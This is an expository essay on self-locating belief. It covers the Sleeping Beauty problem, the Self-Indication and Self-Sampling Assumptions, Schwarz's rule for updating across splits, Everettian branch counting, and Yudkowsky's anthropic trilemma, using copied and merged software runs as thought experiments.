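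Elga acknowledges that it is strange for Beauty's credence in heads to fall from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, when she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world and has not yet taken the drug. He explains that the date has become relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence in heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, so her overall credence in heads is 1/3. She could also have predicted this change on Sunday. Elga therefore takes the case to be a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which implies that someone who is certain of holding a particular credence tomorrow, without new information or any mental mishap in between, should hold it today.

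### The argument for one half

David Lewis replied in 2001 that only new and relevant evidence can justify a change of credence. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she knew then that she would wake whatever happened. Her waking is therefore irrelevant to the coin, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Lewis accepted that T1 and T2 are equally likely, so each has a credence of 1/4.

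Lewis's answer conflicts with Elga's other step. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and her credence in heads becomes (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. So she is 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if the researchers have not tossed it yet. Lewis accepted this. Known chances should guide credence only in someone who has no evidence about how things turn out, and on his view Beauty has such evidence, because she has learned that she is not in the part of the future that exists only if the coin lands tails.

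Some halfers try to keep the credence at 1/2 before and after the announcement. Meacham, in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, reaches this "double halfer" position with the two-stage update described earlier, which sets the credence in each world before dividing it among that world's locations. Learning that it is Monday rules out one location in the tails world but not the world itself, so the credence in tails stays at 1/2.

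| View | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The double halfer's figures are hard to defend for copies, though they look the most natural. A run would keep its credence in tails at 1/2 if it found itself on server A, but would become certain of tails if it found itself on B. Checking the server could therefore raise a run's credence in tails but never lower it. Before checking, the run gives some credence to being on B, so it should expect its credence in tails to rise on average. The same update made repeated measurements seem to confirm the Everett interpretation. The thirder and the Lewisian halfer avoid this problem because both treat the location as ordinary evidence.

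### Weighing worlds by their observers

Two principles extend the dispute to any number of copies. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you multiply each world's prior probability by the number of observers in it who might be you. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from a reference class of observers within each world, so you multiply the world's prior by the *fraction* of that class that has your evidence. In both cases, you then rescale the results to sum to 1.

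If tails produces N runs, SIA gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails a weight of 1/2 × N, so the credence in tails is N/(N + 1). If the reference class contains only the runs that have just woken, SSA gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 × 1 each, so the credence in tails stays at 1/2.

| | N = 2 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tails on waking, SIA | 2/3 | 1,000/1,001 (about 0.999) |
| Tails on waking, SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 |
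| Heads after learning "I am on A", SIA | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads after learning "I am on A", SSA | 2/3 | 1,000/1,001 (about 0.999) |

Both principles give extreme credences when there are a thousand copies. Under SIA, a run is nearly certain of tails before it knows which server it is on, while under SSA, a run is nearly certain of heads once it knows it is on A.

SSA's answer also depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose a million bystanders, who know that they are not the agent, belong to the class however the coin lands. With N at 1,000, the agent's runs make up about one in a million of the class on heads and about one in a thousand on tails. SSA then gives tails a credence of about 0.999 on waking, almost the same as SIA.

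A case from Schwarz's work on belief over time shows how much this choice matters. A coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, you wake in one of 100 rooms and 99 copies of your friend Pedro wake in the others. If it lands tails, Pedro wakes in one room and 99 copies of you wake in the others. Schwarz thinks you should remain 99% confident of heads, because you knew the chance beforehand and have learned nothing that bears on it. SIA gives heads a weight of 0.99 × 1 and tails a weight of 0.01 × 99. These are equal, so your credence in heads falls to 1/2. SSA also gives 1/2 if the reference class includes everyone in the rooms, but 0.99 if it includes only your own successors.

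The set-up fixes the chance of heads and the number of runs, but not the probability of what "I" will find. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue more generally that when agents are duplicated, a physical theory can't always provide a probabilistic description of what all the agents observe. SIA and SSA are proposals for supplying the missing probabilities.

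### The presumptuous philosopher and the nearly certain coin

Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher is the best-known objection to SIA. Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories that the evidence supports about equally. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. The philosopher argues that the second theory is already about a trillion times more probable because it implies more observers who might be us.

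Supporters of SIA can reply that the same reasoning looks sensible when there really is a series of trials. If a machine kept tossing a fair coin, creating one person for each heads and 1,000 for each tails, about 1,000 of every 1,001 people would have been created by tails, so a policy of guessing "tails" on waking would be right for nearly everyone. This reply is stronger for coins than for cosmology, because there is only one cosmos. A count of observers across many trials is then imaginary, and supporters have to explain why it should guide belief.

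Letting credence grow with the number of successors would also bring back the problem of ever-growing confidence in the Everett interpretation. Peter J. Lewis, a philosopher of physics, argued that accepting the Everett interpretation commits one to the halfer answer about Beauty. Papineau and Durà-Vilà replied in *A thirder and an Everettian* that one can accept the interpretation and still answer 1/3.

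SSA gives odd credences about future coin tosses. In a variant of Fred's case, Tuesday is so far away that his successor on Monday tosses the coin that determines whether anyone will wake there. Before the toss, that successor knows he is on Monday, but on the Lewisian view he should still be 2/3 confident that the coin will land heads. If tails would create 999 more copies instead of one, he should be 99.9% confident. Apparently, he could make himself confident of any outcome he wants by arranging to be copied many times if it doesn't happen.

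Schwarz accepts the 2/3 as a case in which rational credence differs from a known chance. Part of the oddity disappears once the other copies are taken into account. Before he knows which moon he is on, Fred's successor is 3/4 confident that he is on Monday, where his credence in heads will be 2/3, and 1/4 confident that he is on Tuesday, where it will be 0. The average is 1/2. With a thousand copies, the first copy's near-certainty of heads is likewise balanced by the other 999 copies' certainty of tails. So the scheme doesn't shift his expected credence in the welcome outcome. The man holding the coin is still confident about a toss that he has no physical reason to think biased, and anyone who finds that unacceptable has reason to prefer Elga's answer.

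### Schwarz's rule for splits

The numbers in Fred's case come from the shift-and-condition rule described earlier. When a centre has several successors, Schwarz adds a step that divides its old probability among them, because together they can't receive more than it had.

The shares are transition probabilities. If τ(v, w) is the share of centre v's probability that goes to centre w, then:

P_shifted(w) = the sum, over every v in the same world, of P_old(v) × τ(v, w)

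On Sunday, Fred gives 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails. The heads centre has one successor, H1, which receives the full 1/2. The tails centre has two, T1 and T2, and nothing favours either, so each receives 1/4. If Fred's successor has no unexpected evidence on waking, these are his new credences, and heads remains at 1/2. If he then learns that it is Monday, he rules out T2, which raises his credence in heads to 2/3. The rule therefore gives the Lewisian halfer's answer without any premise about random sampling. If the tails centre has N successors, each receives 1/(2N), so tails still totals 1/2.

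Meacham brings the total back to 1 by scaling down the credence in every centre in a world by the same factor, which gives the same result for Fred. The two rules differ when several possible selves share one world. Suppose you might be on planet X, Y or Z in the same world, with credence 1/3 in each. The person on X is about to split, and one successor will learn that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. The person on Y will learn that it is Monday, and the person on Z that it is Tuesday. Meacham's rule gives each of the four later centres 1/4. Whichever day you learn it is, two centres remain, one of them descended from X, so your credence in X rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Schwarz's rule gives the successors from X 1/6 each, so your credence in X stays at 1/3 after you learn the day.

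Schwarz's rule avoids the predictable change by assigning unequal credence to some centres in the same world. Before you learn the day, the successors from X get credence 1/6 each, while those on Y and Z get 1/3 each, even though your present evidence might not distinguish them. Schwarz says indifference could still hold for ur-priors, but a copy that carries its beliefs forward can't always give equal weight to every centre that matches its present evidence. This conflicts with the equal-weight claim of linear centred probability, although it doesn't affect the two runs that come from a single split.

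Transition probabilities also need not be equal. They are rules for how much credence should move to each successor, not chances or beliefs. Schwarz would allow a smaller share for a successor in a sceptical scenario, such as a brain in a vat. For the Everett interpretation, the shares have to match the weights that quantum mechanics assigns to the branches, regardless of how many branches there are. Suppose you are evenly divided between a hypothesis that gives an outcome a branch weight of 0.2 and another that gives it 0.6. Seeing the outcome leaves 0.1 for the first hypothesis and 0.3 for the second. After rescaling, you are 75% confident of the second, just as you would be if the weights were chances.

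It also makes little difference to Fred's credences on waking whether he can wonder on Sunday which moon he will wake on. Schwarz thinks Fred can't wonder this if he knows that both will happen, because he isn't missing any information. Others treat "Fred who wakes on Monday" and "Fred who wakes on Tuesday" as separate possibilities even before the split. If they divide the 1/2 probability of tails equally between the two, they get the same credences on waking.

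### Accuracy and sure losses

Schwarz defends the rule by showing that it makes the agent's later beliefs as accurate as possible, judged by its earlier ones. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the squared gap between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If Fred's successors will have credence h in heads, the expected score is:

1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × h²

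This is lowest when h is 1/2. But the calculation averages the scores of the two successors on tails, so they count as one. If tails produces N successors and we add their errors instead, the second term becomes 1/2 × N × h², and the best value of h is 1/(N + 1), which is the answer thirders and SIA give. So the accuracy argument supports halfing only if averaging is the right way to score a group of successors.

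Schwarz argues for averaging accuracy scores because a group of people who share a mistaken belief doesn't get closer to the truth when one of them leaves. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, adds that totalling the scores has absurd consequences. If scores are positive, it would be better for you to split into many people who are badly wrong than to remain one person who is mostly right. If scores are negative, it would be better to remain one person who is badly wrong than to become many who are mostly right. These are good reasons not to make copies for the sake of a higher total. They bear less directly on what copies should believe when someone else has decided how many to make, since no one is then choosing the number to improve the score.

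He also appeals to Reflection, arguing that Fred should not plan to become 2/3 confident of tails when he expects no relevant news. This won't persuade every thirder, since Elga rejected Reflection because of the Sleeping Beauty case. The argument is more persuasive in Fred's case than in Beauty's, because nobody has interfered with Fred's memory.

The other defence concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Schwarz proves that no series of updates can expose an agent who follows his rule to a Dutch book. Any later bet has the same expected value as a conditional bet the agent could have accepted earlier, so a guaranteed loss over time would imply a guaranteed loss from bets accepted at a single time. That is impossible for finitely many bets if the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. The proof assumes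 that the agent cares only about money and accepts any bet with a positive expected payoff. It also assumes that the results of the earlier bets are combined with those of one successor, or with the average across all successors.

If the successors' results are added together instead, there is a Dutch book against the rule. On Sunday, Fred accepts a bet that pays $10 on tails and costs $9 on heads. Each successor then accepts a bet that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. The total loss is $1 on heads and $4 on tails, because two successors bet on tails. Schwarz compares the successors to separate people who each make a sensible bet for themselves, with more people counted in the group if the coin lands tails. The group loses either way, though none of its members bets irrationally. The comparison works if each successor cares only about their own winnings. Copies that share a bank account,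 or bets offered to Beauty, raise further questions about whose losses count.

### Whether yesterday's belief still counts

The January 2025 paper applies this approach to Beauty and concludes, unusually, that her evidence supports heads to degree 1/3 but she should believe it to degree 1/2. The argument for 1/3 begins with four equally likely combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Beauty finds that she is awake, which rules out "heads and Tuesday" and leaves three combinations, only one with heads.

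Schwarz accepts that this is what Beauty's evidence supports but denies that rational belief must always match present evidence. If rational belief also depends on earlier beliefs, Beauty should ask which update from Sunday would serve her best. An update that ignored the risk of forgetting would leave her 50% confident of heads and certain that it was Monday. If the coin landed tails, the memory reset would reproduce that certainty on Tuesday, when it would be false. Schwarz therefore counts both wakings as successors of her Sunday state. Her case then has the same structure as Fred's, and averaging gives a credence of 1/2 in heads. He thinks much of the dispute arises because thirders ask what her evidence supports, while halfers ask how her Sunday belief should develop.

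The two questions may differ less for Fred. If the coin lands heads, there is no Fred on Tuesday, asleep or awake, so he has no fourth possibility to eliminate. Schwarz thinks Fred's evidence arguably supports heads to degree 1/2, which agrees with the rule for splits. One can therefore be a thirder about Beauty and a halfer about Fred. A defender of SIA would still say Fred's credence in heads should be 1/3, because there are twice as many people he might be if the coin lands tails.

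Schwarz also thinks that halfing is still right if Beauty has merely lost track of time. In a case from his *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, a noise will wake you at 3 am if two fair coins both land tails and at 2 am otherwise. When you wake with no idea of the time, you should be 3/4 confident that it is 2 am, and by analogy Beauty should be 3/4 confident that it is Monday. But Beauty wakes on both days if her coin lands tails, while you wake only once, so a thirder can object that the analogy leaves out the feature in dispute. Schwarz himself prefers to treat Beauty's case as a split.

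*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) replies with a case in which Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While she dreams, she has no more evidence about the coin than she had on Sunday, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2. She also can't rule out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When the researchers wake her, she can rule that out, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she gave all four combinations of day and coin result equal credence in the dream, it falls to 1/3.

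The argument works only if Beauty forgets Monday even when the coin lands heads, as she does in Elga's and Lewis's versions. In Schwarz's version, she loses her memory only on tails, so if she were dreaming on Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday. Ackermans shows that this detail also affects Schwarz's averaging rule, which gives heads a probability of 1/3 in Lewis's version, 3/7 in Elga's and 1/2 in Schwarz's. The results differ because a waking on Wednesday can also count as a successor of Sunday, even though Beauty then knows what day it is.

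Ackermans illustrates the problem with a case in which Beauty wakes a million times if the coin lands tails. She learns the date immediately on all of these wakings except the first two. Averaging gives each tails waking only a millionth of the 1/2 credence in tails, so when she wakes without knowing the date, she should be about 99.9998% confident of heads. Ackermans considers averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which brings her credence in heads back to 1/2.

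The repair would cause a problem for copies, however. Suppose tails creates a million runs and all but two immediately learn their number. The two uninformed runs would stay at 1/2, while the others would become certain of tails. No run's credence in tails could fall, so the agent could expect it to rise on average, as it does for double halfers. Dividing credence among all the successors avoids this, but the uninformed runs must then be almost certain of heads. This is the problem of the nearly certain coin again, and it seems to arise whenever an agent carries beliefs across a split whose size depends on chance.

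### Copies that exist before the coin matters

Fred has no dreaming counterpart on Tuesday if the coin lands heads, so Ackermans's argument doesn't apply to him directly. An operator could easily provide a counterpart by copying the agent first, letting the runs on A and B wake briefly, and then tossing the coin. If it lands heads, the operator deletes the run on B. If it lands tails, both runs continue. As before, one run remains on heads and two on tails.

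Schwarz's rule now appears to give a different answer. Each of the four combinations of coin and server gets 1/4 at the split. A run that finds it is still going can rule out "heads and B", so its credence in heads becomes 1/3. With N copies and all but one deleted on heads, it becomes 1/(N + 1), which matches SIA. Schwarz accepts a similar difference for Beauty. His rule gives 1/3 when she wakes on both days however the coin lands and only later gets evidence that rules out "heads and Tuesday".

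In this version, tails gains weight as the number of copies grows for an ordinary reason. Each run was at risk of deletion if the coin landed heads, and the risk was greater with more copies, so survival is evidence of tails. When the operator makes copies only after tails, no existing run faced that risk, because the agent was certain to have at least one successor either way. SIA treats the two procedures alike, in effect counting existence as though it were survival. A run needs this additional assumption to favour a world merely for containing more copies of it. Adding credences over centres and giving copies equal weight are not enough. An agent that carries its beliefs forward therefore needs to know when the operator made the copies, as well as how many are running now.

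## Copies made one after another

The timing of copies matters even when their number doesn't depend on a coin toss. Suppose the operator pauses a run, copies its state, and starts one run on server A and another on server B. Each knows the plan but not which server it is on, so each has a credence of 1/2 that it is on A. A minute later the operator pauses both runs, copies the one on B to server C, and starts all three. They have the same memories of that minute and receive the same message about the arrangement. How confident should a run now be that it is on A?

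Counting the runs gives 1/3. Dividing credence at each split gives 1/2, because the second copying divides only B's half, leaving B and C with 1/4 each. The two answers differ even though every run has complete information about what the operator did.

### A hundred instances of one person

The gap grows quickly with the number of copies. In *The I-Less Eye* (2010), a LessWrong post, rwallace imagines a society whose law allows up to a hundred instances of a person but gives all the property to the original. You order the maximum of 99 copies. A company makes them one at a time and tells each copy its number. It always copies the original, because regulations forbid copying a copy.

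After the first copying, you have a 50% chance of finding yourself the original. If you are, you have a 50% chance of still being the original after the second, and so on. After 99 copyings the chance is 0.5^99, or less than two in a million trillion trillion, instead of the 1/100 you had hoped for. The company has a prototype that is supposed to make all 99 copies at once, so you pay extra for it and turn out to be the original. A friend then points out that the prototype makes the copies one at a time, taking nearly three milliseconds for each, so your chance was 0.5^99 after all.

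The table shows how the order matters with only three copies.

| Procedure | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing: copy the original three times | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Dividing: copy the newest instance each time | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Dividing: copy the original, then copy both instances | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Counting: any order | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

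The post concludes that subjective anticipation is not a fundamental feature of the world, so questions about it need not have a unique answer in situations that human intuition did not evolve to handle. But we can partly answer the question by asking who is supposed to hold the credence of 0.5^99, and when.

### What the copies remember

Nobody in the story ends up with that credence, because each copy learns its number as soon as it exists. The original can therefore work out after each step that it is still the original. The figure is a forecast the customer makes before the first copying, by treating each step as a coin toss that decides whether "you" continue as the original or as the copy.

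*Anthropics*, a reply to the post, defends counting by considering false memories. After two copyings, three people remember the first copying, but the newest copy did not exist when it happened. If you are equally likely to be any of the three, there is a 1/3 chance that your memory is false. The remaining 2/3 is divided equally between being the original and being the first copy, so each has a probability of 1/3. With n people, two of them went through any given copying, so the chance that you went through it as the original is half of 2/n, or 1/n.

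This shows that counting is consistent with a 50% chance at each split for those who really went through it, but not that counting is correct, since the argument starts by giving the three people equal credence. Someone who prefers dividing could also deny that the run on server C has a false memory of the first minute, because the run on C is as much a successor of the earlier run on B as the present run on B is.

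Commenters on the reply raised a different problem. If people remember how many times they have been through the machine, the first copy remembers one copying, while the original and the second copy remember two. The first copy then knows that it isn't the original, and the other two are each 50% confident of being the original, so nobody has a credence of 1/3 or 1/4. The reply's author accepted this and added a note that the post had some issues.

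Counting and dividing agree in such a case. On the servers, a run that knew it had been through two copyings could rule out A, and either method would then have it divide its credence equally between B and C. The methods disagree only when the later copying leaves no trace that lets the runs tell themselves apart.

One of the commenters also described two situations, each matching one of the rival figures. In the first, everyone bets a charity's money that they are the original, without knowing whether they are. With N people, the charity breaks even at odds that reflect a 1/N chance. In the second, whenever someone is copied, an heirloom goes at random to one of the two resulting people. If only the original is copied, a hundred times, the heirloom has a 1/2 chance of ending up with the first copy and a 1/2^100 chance of ending up with the original. Dividing the probability at each copying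 gives the right answer about the heirloom, but it isn't obvious that a person, like the heirloom, passes to only one of the two successors. Supporters of dividing need a better reason, and the best one concerns how beliefs should change.

### Choosing the weights

If every split divides credence equally among the immediate successors, Schwarz's shift-and-condition rule gives credence 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B and C. As in the earlier case of planets X, Y and Z, each run's credences are then unequal although its present evidence doesn't distinguish the three.

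Schwarz suggests that two perfectly rational agents with the same priors and evidence could disagree because only one has earlier beliefs to carry forward. On the servers, a run that lost its old credences but kept its information about the copying could answer 1/3 while the others answered 1/2.

The rule can also give every run 1/3 if the first split assigns 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. But a run on B would then have to give itself extra credence during the first minute because the operator was going to copy it later. If the operator changed the plan, the weights for a split that had already happened would turn out to be wrong.

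A less obvious way to get 1/3 is to skip the middle stage. Schwarz lets the "next" state lie some way in the future, as long as the agent's later evidence includes any relevant evidence it receives in between. A run learns nothing in the first minute about which server it is on, so one could apparently go straight from the original run to the three final ones and give each a third. Equal weights therefore give different answers depending on how finely one divides the history. Avoiding this requires making the weight for a long step equal the product of the weights for the short steps within it, and deciding what the shortest step is.

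One natural rule is to count splits as separate only if the run being copied updates its beliefs between them. If the operator writes three copies from one saved file, none of them is a successor of another, however long the writing takes, so each gets a credence of 1/3. If B runs and updates its beliefs before the operator copies it, the splits are separate. Under this rule, the three milliseconds in rwallace's story matter only if the original is thinking between copies.

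### Reflection across splits

During the first minute, a run that counts is 1/2 confident that it is on A and certain that its confidence will soon drop to 1/3. This seems to violate van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, just as a thirder's change of credence does in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Reflection can fail for centred claims because their truth can change over time. In Schwarz's example, he sees dark clouds and knows that he will soon believe it is raining, but he shouldn't believe it yet. That explanation doesn't help here, because the claim "I was on B just after the first copying" will stay true or stay false for the run. Under counting, the run's credence in this claim still rises from 1/2 to 2/3, whatever it sees. Schwarz's paper on fission has a condition called dynamic stability that rules this out. Rationality should never require confidence in an unchanging claim to rise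 no matter which piece of expected evidence arrives.

Shift-and-condition meets this requirement because the old credence is an average of the possible new ones, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence was, so the new credences can't all be higher than the old one.

If the operator copied B a thousand times instead of once, the run on A would lower its credence that it was on A from 1/2 to about 1/1000, even though nothing had happened to that run or its server. A supporter of counting can say that this drop is correct, since nearly all the runs in its position would be elsewhere.

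The same case has a large literature in physics. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, call their version Once-or-Twice. Alice measures the spin of a particle, and on the Everett interpretation up and down both occur, on different branches. On the up branch only, a device then measures a second particle for her colleague Bob, so there are now three branches. Alice has not looked at any result. If she gives each branch equal credence, her credence in "down" falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Quantum mechanics gives each branch a number called an amplitude, and under the Born rule the probability of a branch is the square of its amplitude's size. This gives 1/2 for the down branch and 1/4 for each of the others, whether or not news of Bob's measurement could have reached Alice yet.

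The disagreement matters a great deal to supporters of the Everett interpretation. If counting were the right rule, their theory would make different predictions from textbook quantum mechanics, and existing experiments would have refuted it.

*The Everett Interpretation* (2021) uses a similar case to argue that naive branch counting is not a coherent probability rule, because it gives the same unbranched history two different probabilities. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) defends a different way of counting, in which branches are equally probable only if they have equal amplitudes. The resulting ratios closely match the Born rule. The operator can't use this method, because runs on servers have no amplitudes.

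Sebens and Carroll reject the charge of incoherence, even though they oppose counting in the quantum case. Before Bob's measurement, Alice is 1/2 confident that the first result was up. Afterwards she is 2/3 confident that it was up, and that it was already up before Bob measured. Her credences are consistent at each moment. The philosopher of physics David Wallace calls the change a failure of diachronic consistency, but someone who accepts indifference can reply that Alice should take into account that there is now one more place she might be.

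A run that changes its credence in this way can be certain to lose money. For example, a ticket might pay $6 if the run trading it was on B after the first copying. During the first minute, each run values the ticket at $3 and would sell one at that price. After the second copying, each values it at $4 and would buy one at that price. The two tickets' payouts cancel out whichever server a run is on, so it loses $1. Sebens and Carroll describe a Dutch book with this structure and credit it to Peterson. But if the runs share one account, which records each first-round sale only once, the gains and losses in this example add up to zero. As with Fred's bets, the result depends on how the copies' winnings are combined.

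*A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) argues against counting branches by comparing two options. The first is a measurement followed by a reward on the up branch. The second adds another measurement on that branch after the reward. If the person who gets the reward doesn't care whether the extra measurement happens, the person choosing beforehand shouldn't care either. Counting makes the second option look better, because two of its three branches contain the reward. The argument is persuasive for measurements that happen constantly and unnoticed, but less so for software, since an operator might reasonably care whether one run or two receive something good.

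### Why the same evidence might still win

Sebens and Carroll's objection to counting in Once-or-Twice also doesn't apply to ordinary copies. They hold that one's credence about which of several matching observers one is should not depend on the state of the rest of the universe. Bob's measurement changes nothing about Alice, her particle or her device, so it should not affect her credence. But they make an exception for changes that create another copy elsewhere in the ordinary way, and a stronger version of their principle implies that such copies should get equal credence. By that standard, starting a run on server C is relevant, and each of the three runs should get credence 1/3.

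This agrees with the simplest argument for counting, which is that agents with the same evidence about their location have no basis for treating the locations differently. Pruss (2023), in *Two ways of evaluating rationality*, finds a credence of 1/2 obvious after a single cloning because he and the clone have the same evidence and exactly one of them is right about being the original. He adds that the case looks different from the forward-looking point of view. Applied to the three runs, his first point supports 1/3, and his second is compatible with dividing.

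Schwarz writes in *Dynamic rationality* that he doesn't think he and Meacham have convinced anyone of their rule, because most philosophers don't believe that past beliefs directly constrain present ones. On their view, a past belief matters only if it is part of the present evidence. He objects that if evidence meant only current sensory input, people would have to give up most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. Philosophers who reject dynamic rules must therefore mean something broader by evidence, and he complains that they rarely explain what.

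Even with a broader notion of evidence, all three runs remember the same minute and the same credence of 1/2. So dividing is justified only if the earlier credence has authority beyond what a memory of it would provide.

Elga's coin argument also creates a difficulty for dividing. Suppose that once all three runs are awake, the operator tosses a fair coin and keeps only A if it lands heads and only B if it lands tails. Consider a surviving run that had credence 1/2 that it was A and 1/4 that it was B. Heads and A has weight 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, while tails and B has weight 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8. The run therefore becomes 2/3 confident of heads, although one run was certain to survive either way. A run that uses counting stays at 1/2. A supporter of dividing can answer that survival is evidence of heads for someone who was more likely to be A. That is consistent, but the supporter must then accept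 a predictable departure from a known chance in order to avoid a predictable change in credence when the operator makes another copy.

When the copies have different numbers of successors, no choice of weights lets an agent both give matching copies equal credence at every stage and keep its beliefs about the first split fixed when the second happens. Keeping those beliefs fixed means giving some matching copies more credence than others.

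### No probability of being a particular copy

dadadarren's perspective-based view, which denied Dr Evil a probability of being the original, would stop this argument at the first split. The run has no credence of 1/2 to preserve or revise, so the order of copying can't change it. On this view, both methods treat "I" as a random draw from a set of copies, and disagree only about how to make the draw.

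In an online exchange about the view, a commenter proposed a game for someone who has split twice into copies named LL, LR, RL and RR. Each copy wins $1,000 for correctly saying "I am LR" or $999 for correctly saying "I am not LR". The commenter would say "I am not LR", which is right for three of the four copies. dadadarren agreed that this policy would earn the copies more money in total but saw no reason to think it better for the person speaking, and would just say "I am LR" to save effort. This indifference is surprising, since "I am LR" loses for three of the four copies.

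The view does allow probabilities when a random process assigns people to places. If a machine creates one person in each of a hundred rooms, there is no such thing as the probability that you are in room 53. If it creates a hundred people and then assigns them to the rooms at random, the probability is 1%.

The server case makes this distinction hard to maintain. Before restarting the three runs, the operator could shuffle their saved states among the servers at random. Each run should then be 1/3 confident of being on A, whether it counts, divides or accepts the perspective-based view. But if the saved states are identical, the shuffle leaves every server with the same contents as before. Someone who divides must therefore accept that shuffling identical files lowers a run's credence in being on A from 1/2 to 1/3. On the perspective-based view, a run has no probability of being on A without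 the shuffle, but a probability of 1/3 with it. Only counting gives 1/3 in both cases.

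## Identical copies merged into one

An operator who can copy a run can also merge identical runs. If two runs have had the same inputs and are still in the same state, the operator can pause both, check that their files match bit for bit, and start a single run from the shared contents. The new run has every memory that either of the old ones had. But if each run adds weight to the possibility that contains it, the merge cuts that weight in half.

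Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, based a puzzle on this in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). In it, you are a computer program holding a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You suspend yourself just before the drawing. If the ticket wins, your computer makes a trillion copies of you and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough to see on a screen that they have won. It then suspends the copies, merges them into one program and starts that program. If the ticket loses, you wake up without having been copied.

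Suppose every run counts equally. Winning then has a weight of 10^-9 × 10^12 = 1,000, and losing has a weight of about 1. A run that has just woken and has not yet looked at the screen should therefore be 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, confident that it has won. After the merger there is only one run whether the ticket won or lost, so the weights are 10^-9 and about 1. The run's confidence that it has won should then fall back to one in a billion.

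The puzzle is what you should expect before the drawing. If you will almost certainly be a winner five seconds after waking, and no winner later becomes a loser, it seems you will almost certainly still be one after fifteen seconds. From your own point of view, you would then have won the lottery by using a little computing power.

### Three premises and the answers to them

The argument depends on three premises:

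1. Each copy adds weight. A possibility with a trillion runs counts a trillion times as much as it would with one.
2. Expectation carries forward. What you should expect at fifteen seconds follows from what you should expect at five seconds and what happens in between.
3. Merging loses nothing. A run that merges with its exact copies continues as the result.

In an ordinary lottery, the first premise amounts to SIA. Yudkowsky uses a quantum lottery, in which every ticket wins on some branch of the universe. He does the same arithmetic by multiplying each branch's quantum weight by the number of runs on it.

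| Answer | Winning, at 5 seconds | Winning, at 15 seconds | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trick works | 99.9% | 99.9% | none of the premises |
| Count the runs again after the merger | 99.9% | one in a billion | expectation carries forward |
| Merging deletes all but one run | 99.9% | one in a billion | merging loses nothing |
| Nobody has a personal future | no expectation | no expectation | expectation carries forward |
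| Identical copies count once | one in a billion | one in a billion | each copy adds weight |
| Copies share a fixed weight | one in a billion | one in a billion | each copy adds weight |
| Choose a policy instead | not needed | not needed | the need for expectations |

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept that the trick works, although nobody else could ever detect it. Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept this, and a small change to the story shows why doing so would be a bad idea. Suppose no run looks at the screen until fifteen seconds have passed. The one remaining run would still be 99.9% confident of having won and would bet accordingly, but in a billion such lotteries, only about one of these runs would win its bet.

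### Counting again after the merger

When Yudkowsky described the problem to Nick Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Yudkowsky objects that this breaks a basic rule of probability:

P(win at 15) = P(win at 15, given win at 5) × P(win at 5) + P(win at 15, given loss at 5) × P(loss at 5)

The right-hand side is 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999, but Bostrom's answer for the left-hand side is one in a billion.

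The conflict disappears if all the figures are taken from the same moment. At fifteen seconds, a run that counts again has a credence of only one in a billion that it had won at five seconds. Both sides agree when that figure is used in the formula. The run's credences, like Alice's in Once-or-Twice, are consistent at each moment but change predictably without new evidence.

Stuart Armstrong's *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) quantifies this inconsistency using an ordinary lottery with million-to-one odds, with value measured in chocolate bars. Armstrong assumes SIA and cares about the average welfare of his future copies, but once he is one of the copies, he cares about himself. Before the drawing, he would not give up one bar so that every copy gets two if he wins, because the expected return is two-millionths of a bar. After the copying, but before he knows the result, SIA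 makes him almost certain that he has won, so he would accept the trade for an expected gain of about one bar. (Armstrong's own figure is about two, which seems to leave out the bar he gives up.) His earlier self would therefore pay to stop his copies from being offered a trade that each of them wants. Armstrong concludes that his intuitions must be wrong, since someone could exploit them for money.

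A commenter replied that ordinary amnesia has the same effect. Suppose you learn that you will soon have a breakdown, forget this conversation and wrongly believe that you will die within the hour. During the breakdown, someone will offer you five chocolate bars two hours later in return for one bar, and you will refuse. It makes sense to give someone two bars now to make the trade for you, since you end up three bars ahead. The commenter is right that paying to get around your later self can be reasonable. But the breakdown gives you a false belief, whereas Armstrong's copies have forgotten nothing relevant to the lottery and, if SIA is correct, are reasoning well.

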